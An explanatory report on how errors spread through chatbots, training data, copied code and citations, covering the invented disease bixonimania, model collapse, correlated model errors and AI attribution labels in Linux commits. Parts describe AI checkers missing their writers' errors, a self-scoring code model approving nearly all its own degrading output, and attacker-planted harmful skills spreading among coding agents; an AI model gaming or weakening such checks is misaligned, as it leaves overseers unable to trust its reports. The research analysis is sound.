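Chatbots were repeating the claims by April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were replies to questions that already named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested common problems such as allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

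Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how material from the web gets into a model's training data. But the chatbots more likely found the posts and preprints through live searches, because they repeated the claims within about four months, and a model's training normally ends months before its release.

In November 2024, a peer-reviewed medical journal published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The article mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition and cited one of the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this peer-reviewed support made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but she does not compare their answers before and after the article.

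The journal retracted the article 16 months later, saying that three of the references were irrelevant, including the one to the fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, *Retraction*, 2026).

In this case, a falsehood passed from preprints to chatbots and, separately, from a preprint to a journal. The two routes would form a loop if the journal article's authors had got the reference from a chatbot that had found the preprint, and if later chatbots had then cited the article as proof. The retraction notice does not explain how the reference got into the article. The authors could have used an AI tool, copied the reference from elsewhere, or found the preprint in an ordinary search and not read it.

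## Errors that return to AI models through training data

Developers train new models on text and code from the web, some of which earlier models wrote. A new model could learn a particular error from this material, such as a false reference or an unsafe way of handling file names, and repeat it to users. Training on AI output could also make a model's output less accurate or less varied in general, which researchers call model collapse. The two problems need separate evidence, because a model can be very accurate on average and still repeat one false claim.

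### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented example of a model learning a particular error is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes a technique that does not exist. In the 1950s, the journal Bacteriological Reviews printed two articles in a two-column layout. Decades later, the software that digitised them, which was not a language model, read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other.

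The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably for a different reason. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a slip in typing or translation could turn "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, into "vegetative electron microscopy". Readers suggested this explanation after Retraction Watch wrote about the phrase. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) accepts both this explanation and the earlier one, and reports that a Google Scholar search found the phrase in 22 papers. The publisher Elsevier first defended its use in one paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

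To find out whether AI models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the 1950s articles and examined how they continued them. GPT-3 consistently wrote the phrase. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also wrote it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase.

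The researchers compared public information about these models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data, so GPT-2 might have been trained on the phrase without memorising it.

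It is much less clear that AI put the phrase into new papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as AI writing tools spread, but the translation error could also have kept producing it. Most of the papers the first investigators found had authors from Iran, and Retraction Watch treats the phrase as a possible sign of paper mills, which often reuse text. Nobody has traced the phrase in any paper to a model's output.

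### Known flaws in a training collection

The Stack v2 is a public collection of almost 583 million code files, made for training AI models. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) checked how many of these files were later corrected. They looked up each file's fingerprint in World of Code, the archive used in the studies of orphan vulnerabilities, and searched for commits in any public project that replaced that version with a newer one. They counted the older version as faulty if the commit message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", and as vulnerable if the message gave a CVE number.

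| | Full collection | Cleaned collection |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Of these, files that a bug fix had changed | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Of the files with a bug fix, those whose fix named a CVE | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The percentages come from samples of one in 128. For CVEs, the researchers also searched the whole cleaned collection, which is meant to be the more reliable one. They found 19,944 files with a later security fix, covering 6,947 different CVEs. The collection dates from 2024, but many of the newer versions had existed for years, with a median date of June 2020.

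These counts could be too high or too low. When the researchers read 20 of the supposed bug fixes, three were not clearly fixes. A commit that names a CVE may also change files that never contained the flaw. But the method misses flaws that nobody has discovered and fixes whose commit messages don't mention the flaw.

The 19,944 files make up about one in 4,400 files in the cleaned collection, and Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test whether they affect what a model writes. A model tends to write the most common version of something, so a flaw in a popular pattern is a greater concern than a flaw in one unusual file, which probably has little effect. That tendency would explain why chatbots so often reproduced the old path traversal flaw. Deleting files with a known CVE would probably not stop this, since a snippet pasted into a small project rarely gets its own CVE.

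### Why a model may never learn a rare false reference

Zhao and colleagues disagree with Tay about whether later models will learn nonexistent references from published papers. Nobody has tested this directly, but several studies have examined how often a model must see a true fact before it can recall it.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained models on ordinary web text mixed with short biographies of 20,000 invented people. They controlled the number of repetitions, so that some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 repetitions. These models had only about 40 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), and much larger models should need fewer repetitions.

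The closest evidence for a commercial model comes from testing how well it recalls real references. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics without searching the web. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count. The relationship changed at around 90 citations, and the model reproduced references almost word for word only above about 1,200. It learned titles and first authors earliest and barely learned publication years.

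Google Scholar showed 43 citations for the nonexistent article by Williamson and Piattoeva, which is below both of these thresholds. Elsevier's made-up formatting example had more than 500, which is between them. The lower threshold is uncertain because the sample consisted of papers that GPT-4.1 recommended. Half of them had more than 800 citations, and few were obscure.

The thresholds should also fall as models grow. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the results. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

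accuracy = σ(α log *P* + β log *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. Because the two logarithms are added, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. The formula explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Because *S* counts works on a topic, not appearances of a particular reference, the formula cannot be used to estimate how many copies of a false reference would be enough.

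Recent models store far more rare facts than they can readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to continue, or asked about the fact straight after the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions without being allowed to reason first. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

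A current model may therefore have stored a false reference that it rarely mentions. But a model is more likely to learn a false reference from Wikipedia than one from a few obscure papers, because many other sites copy Wikipedia and developers are likely to give it priority in training.

The results also help interpret the test of "vegetative electron microscopy", which likewise gave models the original text and asked them to continue it. That test shows that GPT-3 had stored the phrase, but not how often it would suggest the phrase to someone writing a new paper about, say, cellulose.

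Training data may also contain the correct version of an error. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's physics example, correct citations outnumbered misprinted ones by about 20 to 1, so a model trained on all of them would usually reproduce the correct details. A citation to a nonexistent article has no correct version. An insecure way of writing a file server may be more common than the secure way, in which case a model learns the insecure way best.

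If a new model cites the nonexistent Williamson article, it is hard to tell whether the model learned the reference from its training data, because models can also invent the same reference independently.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought wide attention to the fear that AI models would get worse in general. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The resulting model generated a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation, and so on.

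"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment in which each generation of a language model was trained on text produced by the previous one. When none of the original text was kept, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The damage was only minor when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

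Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one sentence in a million mentions a certain disease, and that a perfect model writes a million sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If a model's output never mentions a rare disease and the original text is gone, no later generation of models can learn about the disease from this data. A topic mentioned in one sentence in a thousand would almost certainly still appear in the output. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

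Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) had already replied to an earlier version of the work in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* before the Nature article appeared. They pointed out that most experiments threw away the old data in each generation, whereas new text on the web usually joins the old. They compared the two situations using linear regression, a simple method that estimates how strongly each of several inputs affects a result. They fitted the first model to real data with some random noise. That model then generated new results, again with noise, for the next model to learn from.

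Let *d* be the number of inputs, *T* the number of data points that each generation adds, σ² the variance of the noise, and *n* the generation. In this formula and the next, σ² has nothing to do with the σ function above. If each generation's data replace the old data, the expected error is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

If the data accumulate, it is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

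In the second case, new noise from generation *i* affects only 1/*i* of the combined data. The formula squares errors, so it adds only 1/*i*² to the total. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations there are.

With 10 inputs, 111 data points and a noise variance of 1, the first part of both formulas is 10/100, or 0.1, which is the error of the first generation, trained only on real data. After five generations, the error is 0.5 if data are replaced and about 0.146 if they accumulate.

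The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's. Its middle column covers another case, in which each generation discards all older data but receives enough new AI-generated data to match the size of the accumulated dataset.

| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing amount of AI data | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
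| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.645 |

The middle column shows that more data slows the growth of the error but does not stop it. The error stays bounded only when the original data remain in the training set.

Small language models behaved in a similar way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The models' error on unseen stories rose over the generations when the researchers replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it tests the effect of keeping the first dataset rather than the value of human writing.

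A limit on the average error does not protect against a particular error. Keeping old data prevents model collapse partly because no data is lost, but the data kept includes the misread columns from the 1950s and the file server from 2010.

### Mixing, filtering and checking AI data

Developers now add AI-written text to training data on purpose, which suggests that it doesn't always cause damage. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters each. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch gave clearly worse results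 than training on web text, and mixtures containing this material showed some of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts.

The experiment covered only one round of training on AI text, and the researchers judged the models mainly by their average accuracy in predicting words. That average can hide changes in a model's knowledge of rare subjects. If a rephrasing model changed a few dates in obscure biographies, for example, the average would hardly change. In one of Lu and Zhang's comparisons, which concerned less precise training calculations, two sets of models differed by only about 0.5% on this kind of measure, yet one needed 32% more repetitions to learn the same facts.

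Checking AI-generated data before training on it can help, but the result depends on the checker. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which an outside checker, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each item. It proves for linear regression that this can improve a model at first, but that over many rounds the model moves towards whatever the checker treats as correct. If the checker is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. For software, this implies that a checker unable to recognise path traversal flaws would keep accepting code that contains them, however many rounds of checking there were.

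Code seems well suited to such checks because a computer can run it. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four small code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, on their own output for five rounds. They compared no checking, simple outside checks (such as whether the program compiles) and checks in which the model scored its own code. Every model got worse under every policy. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on two standard sets of programming problems:

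| Training data | HumanEval+ solved | MBPP+ solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| After five rounds, no checking | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| After five rounds, code had to compile | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| After five rounds, model scored its own code | 12.2% | 7.1% |

In the fifth round, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that would run, from 33.4% to 89.8%. But none of these checks tested whether the programs gave correct answers. The model's own scores became less useful over time. In the clearest case, they rose while the code got worse, and the model was approving nearly everything.

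Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside checks. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, since self-scoring gave the best final HumanEval+ result for three of the four models. The experiment also kept no human-written code in the training loop, the condition under which collapse is most likely. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) retrained a code model on its predecessor's output for ten generations and also found that errors accumulated.

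A developer with good tests could reject programs that give wrong answers, but ordinary tests seldom check for security flaws. In the *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* experiment, most of the working programs were insecure. A model trained on every program that worked could solve more problems and still repeat the same vulnerabilities.

None of these studies found collapse in a leading commercial model. The companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot easily look for collapse, and they cannot tell how much of the data is AI-written or how carefully the companies filter it. The direct evidence that "vegetative electron microscopy" persists comes from models that are now several generations old. Repeating the completion test on newer models would be easy, but the result would be harder to interpret because those models were probably also trained on articles that explain the mistake,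 which contain the phrase too.

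## When errors multiply and when they die out

When two errors enter by the same route, one can stay in a single project while the other spreads to thousands. How far an error spreads depends largely on how often people and AI systems reuse the faulty item, and how often they notice the error when they do.

### The onward rate

Suppose that others reuse each faulty item *k* times on average, and that each reuser has a probability *d* of catching the error and leaving it out. An item can be a file, a reference or a sentence in an encyclopedia. The onward rate, the average number of new faulty copies per faulty item, is then

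*m* = *k*(1 − *d*)

The original leads to *m* copies on average, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

The table shows three cases with *k* = 3. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of catching the error (*d*) | Onward rate (*m*) | Expected total after ten rounds of reuse | Expected total in the end |
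|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 32 | Grows until something limits it |

Slightly worse checking quadruples the final total in the second row and removes the limit on it in the third. The boundary is at *d* = 2/3, where the onward rate is 1 and each faulty item leads to one more. Above that rate, growth continues until few new projects are left to reach or people act on a published warning.

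The difference takes time to show. After three rounds, the expected totals are 3.4 for *d* = 0.7 and 5.4 for *d* = 0.6, so an early count of copies would not reliably show which errors will die out.

Chance also matters, so one error may spread widely while a very similar one disappears. Mathematicians call this kind of model a branching process. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) gives the standard result that every chain eventually dies out if the average is 1 or less. Above 1, a chain can still die out by chance. For example, if each item is reused exactly three times and *d* is 0.6, about 56% of errors disappear, many of them because all three of the first reusers catch the mistake.

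### A few items account for most reuse

The model uses an average, but reuse is very uneven. The 3,014 copied files in Reid, Rahkema and Walden's study averaged about 1,010 copies each, yet 305 had only one.

Packages show the same pattern. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner modelled how better or worse maintenance of one Python package would affect the packages that depend on it (*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, 2026). About 80% of the total effect came from roughly 700 packages, or 0.1% of those on PyPI. Robinson and colleagues found that the ten most widespread vulnerabilities in npm affected 49% of all packages with a vulnerability in their dependency tree.

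This makes an average misleading. Suppose that *d* = 0.6 and that one file in 100 is reused 300 times while the other 99 are never reused. An error in a randomly chosen file has a 99% chance of not spreading, but an error in the popular file produces about 120 faulty copies. The average is still three reuses per file and the onward rate is still 1.2, which wrongly suggests steady growth.

Whether the error keeps spreading depends on which projects made those copies. If they are small projects that nobody copies, the spread stops at about 121 faulty items, although the average onward rate was above 1. If popular projects tend to copy from other popular projects, an error can keep spreading even when the average onward rate is below 1.

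Researchers have studied this second case in infectious diseases. In *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading*, Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel (2025) simulated outbreaks in which each patient infected 0.9 others on average, but some infected many more. They then added a weak tendency (a correlation of 0.08) for people who infect many others to have caught the disease from someone who also infected many. This raised the minimum size of the largest 1% of outbreaks from about 100 cases to about 1,000. By their formula, such a disease could spread indefinitely at a correlation of about 0.09. Nobody appears to have measured the corresponding tendency for faulty code or references.

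### The effect of delay

The longer an error stays undiscovered, the more times people reuse it. Suppose people reuse a faulty file once a month until somebody repairs it, and each reuser catches the error 80% of the time. If the repair takes three months, *k* is 3 and the onward rate is 0.6. If it takes six months, *k* is 6 and the onward rate is 1.2. Here, the longer delay turns an error that would have died out into one that spreads, even though reusers catch it just as often.

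The relevant delay lasts until each copy is repaired, even if someone announces the flaw sooner. In one study described earlier, the median repaired copy was fixed 640 days, or about 21 months, after the original. If a copy were reused once a month over that period, reusers would have to catch more than 95% of errors to keep the onward rate below 1. Most copied files are probably reused far less often, especially as they age, but popular ones may be reused more.

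### Why a second check may add little

A second check raises *d* only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two independent checks each catch 60% of errors, both miss only 16% (40% of 40%). With *k* = 3, the onward rate falls from 1.2 to 0.48, and the expected total is about two. But if the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, *d* stays at 0.6 and the onward rate stays at 1.2.

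In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed the cases between these extremes for systems that run several separately written programs and use the majority's answer. Their central point was that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer to handle correctly. Two programs can therefore fail together even if their programmers never communicated, because both are more likely to fail on the hard inputs.

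Let *p* be the average chance of failure, and let σ² be the variance of difficulty, which measures how much the chance of failure differs from one task to another. Then

chance that both fail = *p*² + σ²

Suppose two systems each have a 50% chance of failing on each hard task and never fail on the rest, and that the same 10% of tasks are hard for both. Each system's average chance of failure is 5%, so both would fail on 0.25% of tasks if their failures were independent. But both fail on a quarter of the hard tasks, which is 2.5% of all tasks and ten times the independent estimate. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance in the chance of failure across tasks. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the independent estimate is correct only if every task is equally difficult.

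Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a writer and a checker:

chance that an error gets through = writer's average failure rate × checker's average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the tasks where the writer tends to make them. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the checker misses half of the errors on the hard tasks and none on the others. In a test with errors planted evenly across all tasks, it would catch 95% of them. But the writer makes errors only on the hard tasks, so the checker catches 50% of the real ones. With *k* = 3, the onward rate estimated from the test is 0.15, while the true rate is 1.5.

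Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. The ratio is 10 in this example (50% divided by 5%) and would be 1 if the writer and checker failed independently. It can fall below 1 if the checker is strongest where the writer is weakest, a possibility Littlewood and Miller described in an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's theory. A conventional program that tests every file address for path traversal might have this advantage over a language model, because it does not rely on examples of typical code.

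### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

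Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers tempt people and models alike, so models should be expected to agree more often than if they chose at random. But the reason for the agreement doesn't matter to someone relying on a second model as a check.

Newer measurements of how often models share errors vary widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested models on difficult science questions, and its measure of shared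 wrong answers ranged from 0.465 for one pair to 0.021 for another. Some pairs therefore check each other much better than others.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The true gap may be smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation in any group.

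*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, coding agents using 23 models wrote it in three programming languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that had passed an initial screening. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

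Most of the faulty versions contained the same geometry mistake. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For three points almost in a line, that circle is far too large. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

Majority voting among three versions still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the single versions' failures, and voting is good at removing an outlier. Voting could not help when two of the three versions had the same geometry mistake. The share of flawless results rose less sharply, from 56% for single versions to 68% for groups of three.

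Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 contest problems. In 65.9% of pairs, the two solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. A vote among five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% if all five came from one model. Rewording the request made almost no difference. Many of the models were small or old, and the researchers removed the easiest and hardest problems, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents.

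### How many errors AI reviewers catch

These studies compare models that do the same job. For the branching model, it is more useful to know how often a reviewer catches someone else's error.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked three current Claude models to review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a popular web framework. All 90 had passed the project's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

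| Reviewer | Wrong changes caught, low effort | Wrong changes caught, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

With *d* = 0.55, the best result in the table, an error dies out only if each faulty item is reused fewer than 2.2 times on average. This limit is too pessimistic for errors in general, because ordinary tests had already removed the errors that were easy to catch. Also, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the reviewers' "misses" may have been reasonable decisions.

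Reviewers do better when they know what kind of error to look for. *Broken by Default* (2026) returned 89 pieces of code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. Each contained a flaw that a mathematical proof tool had confirmed, and the models identified 70 of them (79%). Sun and colleagues found a similar rate, 70%, when they asked agents about bugs in code the agents had just written. However, a reviewer that called all code insecure would score 100% on a test like *Broken by Default*'s, so the 79% means little without a false-alarm rate.

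Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested second reviews on 30 pieces written by a Claude model, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment could not show whether Claude was especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

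A review can also add errors if the reviewer rewrites the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems and had each review the other's solutions without running them. Claude Opus 4.7's reviews raised GPT-5.5's share of correct solutions from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's reviews lowered Claude's share from 91.4% to 82.8%, because they fixed three solutions but broke 13 correct ones, each of which counts as a new original error in the branching model.

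Using a different model therefore doesn't guarantee a better check. The reviewer has to be good at the task and fail on different cases from the writer. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired AI-written programs with each other and with programs that people wrote before LLMs. Pairs could be more reliable than single programs, especially when one program was AI-written and the other human-written, but the gain depended on the programming language and on how the models were set up.

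### Three shapes of spread

The same number of faulty items can arise in three ways, each needing a different remedy. In a deep chain, people copy from copies, as scholars do when they take a reference from someone else's reference list. In a wide spread, many people copy directly from one source, as with the forks that carried react-codeshift. In independent repetition, people end up with the same error without copying each other, as when similar models give unrelated developers the same insecure template.

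The table below uses illustrative numbers to compare 121 faulty items of each shape. In the chain, each faulty item leads to three more, for four rounds (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81).

| Shape | Faulty copies whose owners took them directly from the original | Faulty items if one in three users had caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep chain | 3 | 31 |
| Wide spread | 120 | 81 |
| Independent repetition | 0 | About 81 |

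In a long chain of copies, checking at every step works best. If each check catches one error in three, the total number of errors falls by about three quarters, because catching an error also prevents all later copies of it. Correcting the original does much less, since most people in the chain have never seen it.

An error that spreads widely through direct copying calls for a careful check of popular sources before others reuse them, then a quick correction and a message to everyone who copied directly. Package dependencies often follow this pattern. *PyPitfall* (2025) built dependency trees for 378,573 Python packages and found that the most common depth was one step, though the deepest tree had 23 steps. One package, setuptools, appeared in these trees 7.3 million times.

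With independent repetition, there is no original to correct, so the remedy is to change the model or its instructions, or to check its output automatically every time. Suppose a model gives the same flaw to 1,000 developers, and each case has an onward rate of 0.5. The expected total is 2,000 faulty items, and stopping all copying would still leave 1,000.

Shared errors among models could make this third shape especially persistent. If several models tend to write the same flaw because they treat it as normal, they may also tend to miss it when reviewing. The evidence on shared mistakes makes this plausible, but Ghanem notes that nobody has directly measured whether models fail together across writing, defending and testing software.

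### Which numbers are known

Researchers have counted reuse (*k*) for millions of files and packages, but not separately for items that contain an AI-introduced error. They have measured repair delays mainly for human errors that somebody eventually discovered. The figures for *d* come from experiments in which researchers told a model to review something. We do not know how often a programmer or an agent notices an error while reusing real code, or how often an author notices one while copying a reference.

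It may be possible to estimate the onward rate without knowing *k* or *d*. Since the average total is 1/(1 − *m*), the onward rate is

*m* = 1 − 1/(average total)

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, used this relationship to study monkeypox in the 1980s. They estimated an onward rate of 0.30 from the sizes of the outbreaks, the same as the rate from detailed records of who had infected whom. The same formula gives the rate of 0.77 reported earlier for Simkin and Roychowdhury's study of misprinted citations, which were human errors.

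The method needs a fair sample of errors, including those that nobody copied. The react-codeshift case cannot be used to estimate the onward rate for invented package names in general, because it attracted attention only after the name had reached hundreds of repositories.

*EVOMAL* (2026) comes closest to a direct measurement for AI agents. It estimates an onward rate for harmful skills in libraries that coding agents write and reuse. But an attacker planted the first of those skills, and the experiment's five rounds can be too few to show whether the harmful skills will die out or take over. An equivalent study of accidental errors would start with a random sample of AI-written flaws, recorded when they first appeared, and count the copies of each a year or two later.

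## Tracing an error to its source and to its copies

Someone who finds a flawed function may want to trace the error back to its source by searching the project's history for when it was introduced. They may also want to trace it forward to copies in other people's projects, which requires different records.

### From a faulty line back to its author

In software, the search usually begins with git blame, which shows the last commit to change each line. That commit may not be the one that introduced the mistake. If someone later reindented the whole file, every line appears to date from that day until the investigator tells Git to ignore the change. Git can also follow lines that a developer moved from another file in the same repository, but it cannot search other repositories, so a function pasted from one of them looks like the work of whoever pasted it.

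The investigator can then check the commit for an AI tool's label, such as a co-author line. Whether a label appears depends partly on settings. According to *Agent or Human?*, Claude Code users can replace its label with any text, and Cursor users can turn theirs off. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise in labelled commits may therefore result from a new default, even if Copilot wrote no more code than before.

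Labels can also be wrong. *Agents on the Patch Path* points out that Git does not verify them, so anyone can add a line crediting an AI tool. A name that looks like a tool's may belong to a person. Claude, for example, is a common French first name.

A label can survive squash merging if the maintainer keeps the co-author lines in the combined message. If they are gone, the pull request may still show the original commits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) searched the first 12 commits of each pull request for labels, but treats its counts as minimums. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that copying code elsewhere can separate it from its label.

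AI contributions are often never labelled in the first place. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course and found no AI co-author lines. If students credited AI at all, they did so in ordinary prose, such as a sentence in a project's introductory file.

### The Linux kernel's AI label

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, tried to make labels on AI-assisted code compulsory. They began discussing this in July 2025 and added a rule to their documentation by early 2026, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Contributors who used AI had to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model. A separate "Signed-off-by" line certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*,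 only humans may add that line, and they are responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code they submit.

In July 2026, Corbet (2026) circulated a proposal called *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, which would replace the tool and model names in patch attribution labels with "LLM". The proposal described the names as free advertising that added little useful information. But if a model turned out to be prone to a particular mistake, the names would help developers find other commits made with that model. Another developer suggested listing what the LLM had done, such as design, code or tests. Corbet also said that at least one maintainer removed the labels before accepting patches.

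Few contributors followed the rule. The news site LWN counted 18,533 changes made for Linux 7.3, of which 1,884 (10%) had the label. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. They may not use LLMs for every change, but if even half of the changes involved AI, only about one in five of those had the label.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors did not know about the disclosure rule and others deliberately ignored it. In an email discussion, one kernel developer argued that nobody could prove a contributor had left out a label, so the rule penalised only honest people. Another replied that contributors who hide their AI use lose maintainers' trust.

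Developers may face little penalty for disclosing that they used AI. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that commits that explicitly credited AI received only slightly more scrutiny than others, with no sign of a backlash. However, developers may be more willing to credit AI in projects where they expect a friendly response.

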